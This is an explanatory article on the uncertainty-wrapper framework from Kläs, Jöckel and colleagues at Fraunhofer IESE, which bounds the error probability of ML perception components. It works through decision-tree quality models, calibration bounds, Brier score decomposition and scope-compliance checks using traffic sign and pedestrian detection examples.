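# Kläs and Jöckel's framework for building uncertainty wrappers

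## What an uncertainty wrapper is and what it estimates

An uncertainty wrapper is software that surrounds a trained machine-learning model and estimates, for each of the model's outputs, an upper bound on the probability that the output is wrong. Michael Kläs and Lisa Jöckel, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (Fraunhofer IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, described how to build one in *A Framework for Building Uncertainty Wrappers for AI/ML-Based Data-Driven Components*, a paper for WAISE 2020, a workshop on AI safety engineering. Their example was a camera system that detects pedestrians. The wrapper does not change the model or need access to its inner workings, so the same procedure works for any data-driven model (one learned from data), such as a neural network or a support vector machine.

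### Why a model's own score is not enough

Engineers can write down what a conventional software component should do, but they can only partly specify a component that recognises traffic signs. As Bandyszak, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2021) point out in *Handling Uncertainty in Collaborative Embedded Systems Engineering*, nobody can state which sign the component should report for every possible combination of pixel values. Developers instead supply labelled examples from which an algorithm generalises, and some of the component's outputs will be wrong. If those outputs feed a safety-related function such as emergency braking, the surrounding system has to decide how far to rely on each one.

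The simplest estimate of a model's uncertainty is its overall error rate on a test set. A model that misreads 1% of the test images then gets an uncertainty of 1% for every image, whether it shows fog or sunshine. Many models also produce a score for each output, which users commonly read as a probability. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) object that such scores are mostly not real probabilities, and that they tend to be overconfident because they come from the same data that trained the model. More elaborate methods exist for neural networks, such as deep ensembles, which train several networks and combine their answers. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) notes that deep ensembles also lack a probabilistic guarantee.

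### The probability of a named failure

Work on uncertainty wrappers uses a narrow definition of "uncertainty", a term with many meanings in machine learning. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) define it as the probability u of a specific failure mode, and certainty as c = 1 − u, so u is meaningful only once that failure has been defined. This is easy for traffic sign recognition, where the model fails if it reports the wrong class, such as "stop sign" for an image of a speed limit sign.

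A wrapper's uncertainty estimate depends on what counts as a failure, as pedestrian detection shows. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) compared the detector's box with the true box around the pedestrian. They accepted the detection if the overlap was at least 0.25 of the total area the two boxes covered. With a threshold of 0.5, fewer detections would pass and the uncertainty would probably rise, even with the same detector. The task also covered only pedestrians who were actually present. Drawing a box around an empty patch of road is a different failure, and a wrapper for it would need its own data.

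No one can observe the uncertainty of a single output, only whether the output is right or wrong. A wrapper has to estimate the uncertainty from many similar cases, and an estimate from a finite sample can be too low. Gerber and colleagues therefore reserve the term *dependable uncertainty estimate* for an upper bound on the uncertainty that is justified at a stated confidence level. The confidence level is the probability, over random draws of the data used to compute the bound, that the bound is not too low.

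### Estimates from inside and outside the model

Gerber and colleagues distinguish *in-model* estimation, where the data-driven model provides an uncertainty estimate along with its output, from *outside-model* estimation, where an independent component provides the estimate. An uncertainty wrapper is an independent component of this kind.

Kläs (2018) gives an argument for the separation in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*. Good outputs and good uncertainty estimates do not necessarily require the same inputs. Knowing that an image has a low resolution does not help a model recognise the object in it, but it is a reason to expect more errors. Many learning methods discard such information during training because it does not improve the output. A separate component can keep it, and can also use data from sensors that the model never uses.

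Bandyszak and colleagues add that a wrapper's estimates are unbiased because they do not rest on the model's training data. Developers can also recalibrate a model's own scores after training, as Jöckel and colleagues acknowledge in their medical study, so this advantage is not entirely exclusive to wrappers. The strongest argument for an outside component is that it uses further information about the situation, which recalibration does not add.

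### Three sources of uncertainty

The wrapper's design follows a classification that Kläs and Vollmer proposed in 2018. They sorted the causes of wrong outputs into three layers and drew them as an onion.

The core source of uncertainty is model fit. A learned model only approximates the true relation between input and output, because it has a limited number of parameters and training examples. A network trained on few images of a rare sign may misread that sign even in a sharp, well-lit picture.

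The next layer is input quality, which the early papers call data quality. Rain, backlight or a dirty lens makes a sign harder to recognise. Kläs defines this part of the uncertainty as the uncertainty that testers observe in a situation minus the part that model fit explains.

The outermost layer, scope compliance, concerns use of the model outside its *target application scope*, the conditions for which it was intended and tested. For a sign recogniser, the scope might be all valid traffic signs in Germany as seen from passenger cars in 2016. A car that uses this model on American roads is outside the scope. Less obviously, so is a car that still uses it in Germany in 2017, when, by Kläs's count, more than 40 signs were new, changed or obsolete.

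The scheme is useful in practice because each layer calls for different work. Developers measure model fit by ordinary testing, study input quality by relating errors to conditions, and handle scope compliance by monitoring where and when the model runs. Whether a problem belongs to input quality or scope compliance depends partly on how the developers define the scope. Snow, for example, is a problem of input quality if they include winter driving in the scope, and of scope compliance if they do not.

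### From the classification to a building process

A year later, Kläs and Sembach (2019) introduced the wrapper in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*. They set out the concept and the mathematics, including the equations that quantify uncertainty from the different sources and combine it into one figure. The work was part of CrESt, a project on collaborating embedded systems funded by the German research ministry. Engineers still lacked a way to turn these equations into a working component until Kläs and Jöckel (2020) provided an architecture and a tooling framework for building and validating wrappers.

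Fraunhofer IESE still uses the approach. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the same three sources of uncertainty, and the institute offers the wrapper to companies. It also takes part in standardisation through a 30-month project, described on its *UncertAInty* page, that contributes to ISO/IEC TS 25223, an international specification on uncertainty in AI systems.

### The architecture: one traffic sign, three situations

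Suppose a vehicle wants to join a platoon, a group of vehicles that drive together, and needs to know the current speed limit. A neural network processes the camera image and outputs "speed limit 50". The wrapper also receives the GPS position and a rain sensor reading.

The *scope model* uses the GPS signal to derive a scope factor, in this case whether the vehicle is in Germany. The *scope compliance model* uses the scope factors to calculate how likely it is that the vehicle is outside the target application scope. The *quality model* turns the rain signal into a level of precipitation. Precipitation is a *quality factor*, a measurable property of the situation that affects how often the data-driven model errs. If no suitable sensor exists, a second neural network can detect rain in the image instead. The *quality impact model*, a decision tree, uses the quality factors to assign the situation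 to a group of situations with similar error rates. A final step combines the scope and quality results into a single bound.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, put numbers to three cases, at a confidence level of 99.99%:

| Case | Position | Rain | Network's output | Wrapper's bound on the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New York | 0 mm/h | speed limit 50 | under 100.0% |
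| B | Germany | 0 mm/h | speed limit 50 | under 0.2% |
| C | Germany | 7 mm/h | speed limit 50 | under 1.7% |

The 99.99% is the confidence level that the user requests from the wrapper, not a measure of how sure the network is. In case B, the wrapper puts an upper bound of 0.2% on the probability of a misread sign, and the procedure that computes this bound has at most a 0.01% chance of setting it too low.

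The network's output is the same in all three cases, so a system that received only this output could not tell them apart. The wrapper's uncertainty estimates let the system treat them differently. If it tolerates one misread sign in a hundred, it can act on the output in case B, but in case C it should slow down or consult another source, such as a map. Case A has the same dry weather as case B, and the quality factors alone would suggest a low uncertainty, but the scope check overrides them and raises the bound to 100%, which gives no assurance that the output is correct. Kläs and Sembach make the worst-case assumption that outputs outside the scope are never correct, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside it. The percentages come from a simplified example and are not test results for a particular network.

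### The building steps

The building process runs as follows.

1. Define the target application scope and the failure whose probability the wrapper is to bound.
2. Choose the quality factors and scope factors, and build the quality model and scope model that measure them.
3. Assemble separate datasets for training, calibration and testing, the last two representative of the target application scope.
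4. Run the data-driven model on this data and mark each output as correct or wrong.
5. Grow the decision tree of the quality impact model on the training data, so that each leaf collects situations with similar error rates.
6. Calibrate the tree by computing, from the calibration data, an upper bound for each leaf at the requested confidence level.
7. Set up the scope compliance model and combine its result with the bound from the tree.
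8. Evaluate the finished estimates on the test data.

Not every application needs all eight. In their medical study on classifying blood cells, Jöckel and colleagues built no scope model because all their samples came from within the intended scope. Getting suitable data is the hard part. Bandyszak and colleagues ask for a representative set of cases, preferably with labels for defects such as rain or blur, and suggest artificially adding such defects to existing images where labelled examples are missing.

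### Measuring the quality of the estimates

Because a single uncertainty estimate cannot be checked against a single outcome, evaluation needs many of them. The papers on wrappers use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. With uᵢ as the estimate for output i, and eᵢ as 1 if that output was wrong and 0 if it was correct, the score over N outputs is

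Brier score = (1/N) Σ (uᵢ − eᵢ)²

Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance equals e(1 − e), where e is the overall error rate of the data-driven model, so no estimator can change it for a given set of outputs. Resolution is the mean squared distance between the overall error rate and the error rates of the groups that the estimator distinguishes. Unreliability is the mean squared distance between the estimates and the observed error rates in those groups. Unspecificity is variance minus resolution, which is the variation that the grouping leaves unexplained. Overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from estimates below the observed error rate, which is the dangerous direction in a safety function.

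Kläs and Jöckel link each of these quantities to a part of the wrapper. Sorting situations into groups raises resolution, calibration lowers unreliability, and the confidence level makes overconfidence less likely. Scope checks lower the variance by changing which outputs the system relies on.

For example, if two groups of equal size, such as dry and rainy images, have error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the overall error rate is 0.2 and the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Each group's error rate differs from the overall rate by 0.1, so any estimator that distinguishes the groups has a resolution of 0.1² = 0.01.

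| Estimates for the two groups | Resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 (overall rate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 (exact) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 and 0.4 (cautious) | 0.01 | 0.00625 | 0 | 0.15625 |
| 0.05 and 0.2 (too low) | 0.01 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.15625 |

The cautious bounds miss the true rates by 0.05 and 0.1. The squares of these errors, 0.0025 and 0.01, average 0.00625, so the score worsens slightly, from 0.15 to 0.15625. This is still better than the 0.16 from using the overall rate. Estimates that understate the risk in both groups by the same amounts get the same score. Only the overconfidence column distinguishes the two sets of estimates, so the studies report it alongside the total.

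Overly cautious estimates can score worse than a single estimate for all images. Bounds of 0.2 and 0.45 would score 0.16625, which is worse than the score for the overall error rate of 0.2. Yet those bounds are safe for both groups, while the overall rate is too low for every rainy image. The overconfidence measure does not reflect this underestimate either, because it compares each estimate with the error rate among all outputs that received it, and the error rate over all images is exactly 0.2.

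## Quality factors and the decision tree

The choice of quality factors limits which situations a wrapper can distinguish. If engineers don't include fog or anything related to it, otherwise similar foggy and clear images get the same uncertainty estimate, even if the model makes many more errors in fog.

### Finding and measuring the factors

Engineers start from assumptions about what makes the task harder. For traffic signs, Groß and colleagues used nine factors: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. For pedestrian detection, Gerber and colleagues recorded the weather (sun position, cloudiness, precipitation, fog, wind and road wetness). They also recorded each pedestrian's type, distance and level of occlusion (how much of the pedestrian is hidden behind something else).

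Some of these assumptions are wrong. Engineers can check a factor by building the wrapper with and without it and comparing the Brier scores. When Jöckel and colleagues did this for blood cells, one candidate factor brought no apparent improvement.

The quality model needs a value for every factor at runtime. Few ready-made measures exist for images. Kläs noted in 2018 that existing data quality models dealt largely with structured data, such as tables. A neural network used in place of a rain sensor will make mistakes, but these need not make the uncertainty estimates wrong if the calibration data contains the network's readings instead of the true weather. The error rate for "rain detected" then includes the cases in which the network was wrong about the rain.

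The factors can include information that the detector does not receive, such as a pedestrian's distance in metres. Distance helps predict errors because a distant pedestrian covers few pixels. Since the wrapper is separate, engineers can add a factor later without retraining the detector.

Distance and occlusion are harder to measure on a real road than in the study by Gerber and colleagues, whose data came from a simulator that records where every pedestrian stands. If a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no bounding box from which to estimate the distance, so a car would need another source, such as radar.

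### Growing the tree

The quality impact model is a decision tree that engineers learn from past cases. Each training case is a row of factor values with a label that records whether the model's output was correct:

| Distance | Occlusion | Precipitation | Detector's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 0% | 0 mm/h | correct |
| 9 m | 50% | 7 mm/h | wrong |
| 18 m | 10% | 0 mm/h | correct |
| 21 m | 0% | 5 mm/h | wrong |

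CART (classification and regression trees), a standard learning algorithm, starts with all cases in one group. It tries splitting the group on each factor at different thresholds and keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups most uniform. Groß and colleagues measured uniformity with the Gini index, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a share p of the outputs is wrong. The index is 0 if all outputs are correct or all are wrong, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half are wrong.

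Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector missed 200 of 1,000 pedestrians. The Gini index of the whole group is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The algorithm compares two possible splits:

| Split | At or below the threshold | Above the threshold | Weighted Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, 12 m | 600 cases, 10% wrong | 400 cases, 35% wrong | 0.290 |
| Precipitation, 2 mm/h | 600 cases, 13.3% wrong | 400 cases, 30% wrong | 0.307 |

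CART splits on distance, which lowers the Gini index by 0.03. This index is twice the variance e(1 − e) from the Brier score, so the split also raises the resolution on the training data by half as much, or 0.015. CART therefore directly improves one of the quantities engineers later use to evaluate the wrapper.

The algorithm then treats each new group in the same way. A second round of splits might give this tree:

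- Distance up to 12 m
  - Occlusion up to 30%: 500 cases, 5% wrong
  - Occlusion above 30%: 100 cases, 35% wrong
- Distance above 12 m
  - Precipitation up to 2 mm/h: 250 cases, 20% wrong
  - Precipitation above 2 mm/h: 150 cases, 60% wrong

For example, a pedestrian might be 9 m away, half hidden by a parked car, in rain of 7 mm/h. The case goes to the first branch because the distance is below 12 m, and then to the leaf with 35% wrong outputs because the occlusion is above 30%. The rain does not affect the result because this branch does not test for precipitation. The 35% describes only the training data, and calibration later replaces it with an upper bound from separate data.

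Without a limit, CART could keep splitting until many leaves held only a handful of cases and reflected chance. Groß and colleagues stopped at a depth of 8, which allows at most 2⁸ = 256 leaves. They then ran the calibration data through the tree and pruned the tree until every leaf held at least 200 of those cases. Leaves with fewer cases give looser bounds. Jöckel and colleagues set the minimum at 200 or 50 cases, depending on the cell type.

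Pruning can also hide a risk. If the leaf for nearby, partly hidden pedestrians held too few calibration cases, pruning would merge it with its neighbour. The merged leaf would have an error rate of 10%, so the estimate for a nearby, partly hidden pedestrian would be based on 10% instead of 35%. Rare but dangerous situations therefore need enough calibration data to keep their own leaves.

### Why the training and calibration data differ

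The tree needs many examples of bad conditions to learn where the error rate changes. Kläs pointed out that a representative sample may contain few such cases and that they are difficult to collect. Engineers can therefore include more of them in the training data than occur in real use. Gerber and colleagues varied the weather uniformly for training. Groß and colleagues added each of their nine defects to the training images at low, medium and high intensity.

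Calibration, by contrast, estimates how often the model errs in each leaf during real use. This depends on how common the different conditions within the leaf are. Suppose a leaf covers all rain above 2 mm/h, and the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in moderate rain and 40% in heavy rain. If the calibration data contains equal amounts of both, the leaf's error rate is 25%. If 95% of the real cases are moderate rain, the true rate is 11.5%. The evenly mixed data overstates the risk here, but it would understate the risk if heavy rain were more common.

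For calibration and evaluation, Gerber and colleagues drew the weather at random from ten years of observations. Groß and colleagues drew from 2.7 million realistic settings, which they had generated from historical German weather data and street locations.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) list two further requirements for data used to estimate error. The data must be unseen, meaning nobody used it to train or optimise the model, and its labels must be correct. They warn that the cases hardest to label are often also those where the model is most likely to fail, so labelling errors may be concentrated where they matter most.

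### Readable trees and hard boundaries

The main argument for a decision tree is that people can read it. Groß and colleagues note that application experts can verify the tree. If it predicted fewer errors in heavier rain, for example, an engineer would notice and look for a fault in the data. Bandyszak and colleagues add, in their chapter of *Model-Based Engineering of Collaborative Embedded Systems* (Böhm, Broy and colleagues, 2021), that safety experts can examine the uncertainty separately from the opaque model. But checking a tree with 256 leaves takes considerable work, even though anyone can follow a single case through eight comparisons.

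The main objection to the decision tree is its sharp thresholds. A pedestrian at 14.9 m and one at 15.1 m are almost equally hard to detect, yet a threshold at 15 m can give them very different uncertainty estimates. In the slides for their talk, Gerber and colleagues show a tree in which increasing the distance from 11.450 m to 11.451 m raises the estimate from 16% to 43%.

Gerber and colleagues answer that such jumps do not make the estimates statistically invalid, because each estimate describes a whole group of cases. But in operation, if the measured distance fluctuates by a few centimetres around the threshold, the estimate will switch between 16% and 43%, and a vehicle that brakes when the estimate exceeds 30% might repeatedly start and stop braking.

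### Five softer alternatives

In their 2022 study, Gerber and colleagues compared the ordinary tree with five methods that smooth these jumps.

A *random forest* averages the estimates of many trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the training cases and considers only some of the factors at each split. The trees have different thresholds, so the average changes in smaller steps than a single tree's estimate.

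A *fuzzy decision tree* can send one case down several branches with different weights. In an example from the slides, a pedestrian at 8.76 m has half its weight on a "near" branch and half on a "middle" branch. One half ends in a leaf with an uncertainty of 0.38. The other half divides equally between leaves with uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.24. The uncertainty estimate is 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.27. A small change in distance shifts the weights only slightly.

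A *soft decision tree* also weights its branches, but uses an S-shaped curve at each split. The remaining two methods, the *fuzzy random forest* and *bagged soft decision trees*, average several fuzzy or soft trees.

The data came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in which a car drove through a town while pedestrians crossed the road up to 25 m ahead. The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used neural network whose existing weights the researchers did not tune for the task. They used 1,204,119 cases for training, 402,040 for calibration and 400,884 for evaluation. They split the calibration and evaluation data by recording sequence, so that near-identical images from one sequence could not appear in both. The confidence level was 99.99%.

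The variance was .20284 for every method, which corresponds to a detector that fails in about 28% of cases. The other results were as follows, with lower values being better:

| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | .12176 | .12109 | .00066 | .0000007 |
| Random forest | .11908 | .00646 | .11261 | .05918 |
| Fuzzy decision tree | .13568 | .01252 | .12316 | .07617 |
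| Fuzzy random forest | .13799 | .00407 | .13393 | .08611 |
| Soft decision tree | .16239 | .00001 | .16238 | .10664 |
| Bagged soft decision trees | .16279 | .00001 | .16277 | .10751 |

All five alternatives to the ordinary decision tree smoothed the estimates, though the random forest smoothed them least. They were also harder to interpret and slower to run. An ordinary tree assigns each case to one leaf, but in a fuzzy or soft tree of height 8, up to 256 leaves can contribute to a single estimate.

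Gerber and colleagues concluded that the right trade-off depends on the application and recommended no single method. The random forest had the best Brier score, but they considered it less attractive in many cases because its unreliability and overconfidence were much higher. They also noted that engineers can keep hard boundaries for selected factors by making those factors categorical, since the softer methods smooth only continuous ones.

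### Are the softer methods really so unreliable?

The ordinary tree scores much better on unreliability than the random forest (.00066 against .11261), but the way of calculating unreliability may explain much of the difference. The usual calculation groups cases with identical estimates. This works well for a tree, where thousands of cases can share a leaf. Softer methods produce almost continuous estimates, so many groups may contain only one case.

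For example, if a detector fails at random in 20% of cases and a wrapper always gives an estimate of 0.2, all cases form one group with an error rate of 0.2. The unreliability is 0, and the unspecificity and Brier score are both 0.16. If each estimate then changes by a different, tiny amount in the ninth decimal place, the estimates are practically as good as before, and the Brier score is still 0.16. But every case is now its own group, with an observed error rate of either 0 or 1, so unspecificity falls to 0 and unreliability rises to 0.16.

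Overconfidence also rises, from 0 to 0.128, because each wrong output is now its own group with an error rate of 100%, and the calculation counts the 20% estimate as a severe underestimate.

The soft tree's results fit this pattern closely. Its unspecificity is .00001, and its unreliability of .16238 makes up almost all of its Brier score of .16239. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the soft tree separated correct from wrong outputs almost perfectly but gave the groups very poor estimates. That is hard to believe of a method with one of the two worst Brier scores. The random forest fits the pattern less closely, perhaps because more of its cases share an estimate.

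This explanation is an inference, since Gerber and colleagues do not state how they grouped the cases. One could test it by sorting every method's estimates into the same number of intervals and recalculating the components. A year later, Groß and colleagues used such intervals, in steps of 10%, to compare other estimators.

The Brier scores do not depend on the grouping. The random forest's score is about 2% lower than the ordinary tree's, and the soft tree's is about 33% higher. On this evidence, the soft trees performed worse, while the random forest was at least as accurate overall and may be much better calibrated than the unreliability column indicates.

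The ordinary tree has another advantage that does not depend on these columns. All cases in a leaf receive the same estimate, so engineers can count the errors among the leaf's calibration cases and use that count to calculate an upper bound. A softened estimate mixes the estimates from several leaves in proportions that change from case to case, so there is no fixed group of cases to count.

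## The calibrated bound, the scope check and what they guarantee

Calibration turns the number of errors in each leaf into an upper bound on that leaf's error rate. Suppose n calibration cases reach a leaf and the data-driven model is wrong in k of them. The observed rate k/n is a reasonable estimate of the true rate, but it is often too low, so engineers add a margin that depends on n and the requested confidence level, CL.

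### From an error count to a bound

If the cases are independent, k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The bound u is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly 1 − CL:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · uⁱ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − CL

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i cases out of n. The solution is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. Unlike some common approximations, it never falls short of the stated confidence level.

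If the leaf contains no errors, only the first term remains. Then (1 − u)ⁿ = 1 − CL, which gives

u = 1 − (1 − CL)^(1/n)

With 200 error-free calibration cases and a confidence level of 0.999, the bound u is about 0.034. If the true error rate were above 3.4%, the chance of seeing no errors in 200 cases would be less than 0.001.

| Calibration cases in the leaf | Errors | Observed rate | Bound at CL = 0.999 |
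|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.69% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1.3% |

A higher confidence level raises the bound only slightly. For 1,000 error-free cases, going from 0.999 to 0.9999 raises it from 0.69% to 0.92%. Halving the bound, by contrast, takes about twice as many error-free cases. The bound of 0.2% at 99.99% confidence in the earlier speed limit example would need at least 4,601 calibration cases in that leaf, all of them correct. A leaf with only the 200 cases that Groß and colleagues set as their minimum cannot have a bound below 3.4% at their confidence level of 0.999. The lowest bound in their study was 0.72%, which requires a leaf with roughly 950 cases or more.

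A finer tree therefore gives more specific bounds, but looser ones. For example, a leaf with 1,000 cases and 50 errors has a bound of 7.5%. Splitting it into two leaves of 500 cases helps if the split separates easy from hard situations. With 5 errors in one leaf and 45 in the other, the bounds are 3.3% and 13.6%, and the system can rely more on the outputs in the first leaf. If the split doesn't separate them and leaves 25 errors in each leaf, both bounds rise to 8.8%.

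### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to one leaf at a time. Over random draws of calibration data from the target application scope, the bound is at or above the leaf's true error rate with a probability of at least CL. Nobody can tell from a single draw whether the resulting bound is too low.

The true error rate is an average over all situations in the leaf, so individual inputs can be much riskier. Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in 98% of a leaf's cases, but 80% in the other 2%, where the pedestrians wear dark clothes at night and no quality factor records this. The average is 2.6%, so a bound of 3.4% is correct, even though it is far below the error rate for the pedestrians in dark clothes. Conformal prediction, which Jöckel and Kläs compared with wrappers, instead guarantees that a set of answers contains the right one with a given probability.

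A high bound can reflect a lack of knowledge rather than a high error rate. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, define certainty as a lower bound on the probability that the output is correct, given what is currently known. An uncertainty of 100% therefore means that nobody knows whether a failure is present, whereas a failure probability of 100% would mean that one definitely is.

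The confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so confidence that all the bounds in a tree hold is lower than confidence in any one of them. At a level of 0.999, each bound has a chance of up to 0.1% of being too low. In a tree with 100 leaves, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach about 10%. This figure is an inference from the method, not a measured result. Engineers who want 99.9% confidence in all 100 bounds together could calculate each one at 0.99999. For a leaf with 200 error-free cases, this would raise the bound from 3.4% to 5.6%.

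### The premises and what breaks them

The binomial calculation assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample from real use. In *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) say this assumption is why the data must be unseen, representative and correctly labelled. For the bound to hold, the cases must also be independent of one another, and the model must operate within its scope.

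Calibration needs unseen data. Bounds are too low if they are calibrated on the model's training images or on the cases used to grow the tree, since CART picks the splits that look best on those cases. Even with fresh data, if a team calibrates twenty trees on one dataset and keeps the one with the lowest bounds, those bounds are low partly by luck. Pruning leaves with too few calibration cases is less of a problem, because that decision does not depend on which outputs were wrong.

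Within each leaf, the calibration data must contain the same mix of situations as real use, but the share of cases in each leaf matters much less. If November is wetter than the calibration data, more cases will reach the rainy leaves, but the bounds for those leaves remain valid as long as the rain itself is similar. A single error rate for all images would be too low that month. The bounds fail if conditions change in a way the tree's factors don't capture, for example if a new type of headlight dazzles the camera and no factor measures glare.

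The formula for the bound assumes independent cases, so a thousand images provide less evidence than it assumes if they show the same few objects. Suppose they show 100 traffic signs, with ten images of each, and the model always reads either all ten images of a sign correctly or none. There are then only 100 independent cases. If the model makes no errors, the bound is 6.7% instead of the 0.69% that the formula gives for 1,000 cases.

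The data of Groß and colleagues has this structure. Their calibration set of 109,760 images comes from 392 recorded approaches to a sign. They made 28 versions of each approach, with different combinations of weather and other defects, and used ten images from each version. They report that errors within a series depend strongly on each other, because conditions such as the weather change slowly or not at all. The effective number of cases must therefore be well below the number of images, and the true confidence level of the bounds may be lower than the stated 0.999. Jöckel and colleagues had the same problem with cells from the same blood sample.

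**Correct labels.** A wrong label can hide an error. If an annotator and the network both overlook a half-hidden stop sign, the network's output counts as correct. A tool by Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues uses a technique called confident learning to pick out labels that are probably wrong, which people then check. Some wrong labels will remain, and the stop-sign example below shows how much they can matter.

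All calibration cases come from the target application scope, so the bounds apply only within that scope. The wrapper depends on its scope check to recognise inputs from outside it.

### Checking the scope

The simplest scope check compares a measurement with fixed limits, such as the vehicle's GPS position with the borders of Germany. The result is nearly a yes or no, and engineers can work out how often the check will fail. But it only detects departures from the scope if somebody anticipated them, so a check of GPS position would miss a redesigned road sign.

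A more general check measures how similar the current inputs are to the development data. SafeML, a method of this kind, collects inputs during operation until it has enough to compare their statistical distribution with that of the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can, for example, call in an operator. As *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) notes, the original method gave no guidance on how many inputs to collect or where to set the threshold, and a later framework addressed both.

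Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) describes an extension, called SCUE, that turns the distance into a number. The researchers took half of a German traffic sign dataset and corrupted the images with effects such as blur and fog. They ran a neural network on 1,500 batches of 50 images and fitted a curve that predicts the network's inaccuracy from the distance between a batch and the training data. They then tried the method on ten batches from each of four datasets:

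| Task | Images treated as in scope | Images treated as out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | German traffic signs: 0.00 to 0.11 | House numbers: 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Person detection | COCO (everyday photographs): 0.01 to 0.15 | Cityscapes (street scenes): 0.43 to 0.47 |

The method separated the datasets clearly in both tasks. But its output is a predicted error rate for a batch, learned from artificially damaged images, so engineers could not simply use it in a wrapper as the probability that the current image is outside the scope. The method also needs a whole batch of images, so it reacts with a delay when a car leaves its scope.

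Kläs and colleagues point out a more basic limit of learned detectors. Engineers can measure the false alarm rate on a representative sample from inside the scope, but they cannot measure the detection rate in the same way because there is no representative sample of everything outside it. In the results from Fraunhofer IESE, an alarm threshold of 0.5 would catch every batch of house numbers and no batch of street scenes, so the detection rate would be 100% or 0% depending on which dataset represented "outside". Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence, but consider it questionable to rely on them in a quantitative safety argument.

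### Combining the two estimates

The wrapper now has two numbers for the current input. The bound from the tree, u_quality, applies if the input is within the scope. The scope compliance model supplies u_scope, the probability that the input is outside. By the law of total probability, the probability of a wrong output is

P(wrong) = P(wrong | inside) · (1 − u_scope) + P(wrong | outside) · u_scope

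Under the worst-case assumption in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, the error rate outside the scope is 1. With u_quality as the bound for the error rate inside, the combined estimate is

u = u_quality · (1 − u_scope) + u_scope = 1 − (1 − u_quality)(1 − u_scope)

The second form counts an output as correct only if the input is within the scope and the model gets it right. When u_quality and u_scope are small, u is almost their sum. With u_quality = 0.2% and u_scope = 1%, u is 1.198%. Since u can never be lower than u_scope, a better tree or more calibration data would hardly help in this example. If the car is certainly in New York, u_scope and u are both 1.

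The worst-case assumption is often too pessimistic, since a German sign recogniser would probably read many French signs correctly. But the assumption can add at most u_scope to the estimate, so it has little effect as long as the car rarely leaves the scope.

The tree's bound has a confidence level because it is calculated from a random sample. That level is harder to carry over to the combined estimate, because the scope estimate usually depends partly on expert judgement. The combined estimate holds at the stated confidence only if the experts were cautious enough.

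### A safety argument for stop signs

Kläs and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole component. Their example is a network that decides whether an image shows a stop sign. A safety violation occurs if the network misses a sign and the component gives no warning that its output may be wrong. The target probability of a violation is at most 0.002, at a confidence level of 0.9999. All the figures are illustrative assumptions.

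They start with testing alone and assume that the car never leaves German public roads. The test set contains 100,000 images with stop signs. To keep the upper bound at or below 0.002, the network must miss fewer than 149 of them, an observed rate of just under 0.15%. With 10,000 images, it could miss at most 5, or 0.05%, for the same bound.

Some use outside the scope is realistic, however. The car may cross into France, or Germany may introduce a new design for the sign. Kläs and colleagues put this probability at 0.0005 and count every such case as a failure. The failure rate p that testing must demonstrate then follows from

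p · (1 − 0.0005) + 0.0005 ≤ 0.002

which gives p ≤ 0.0015.

Next, they add a runtime check that detects possible misses, so that the car can slow down or ask the driver to take over. An uncertainty wrapper could provide this check by flagging every output whose bound is too high. In the example, the check catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. Because the sample is small, the lower bound on this rate at a confidence level of 0.9999 is only about 30%. With that bound, the requirement relaxes to p ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005 − 0.30), or about 0.0021.

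A GPS check can detect trips abroad. If such trips make up half of all out-of-scope use and the check catches 99% of them, it removes 49.5% of out-of-scope use. Testing then only has to show a failure rate of at most 0.0025.

Labelling faults reduce all of these values. Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.1% of the labels are wrong and that each wrong label hides a miss. They therefore add 0.001 to the failure rate from the test:

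| What the argument includes | Failure rate that testing must show | With labelling faults |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also runtime detection of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
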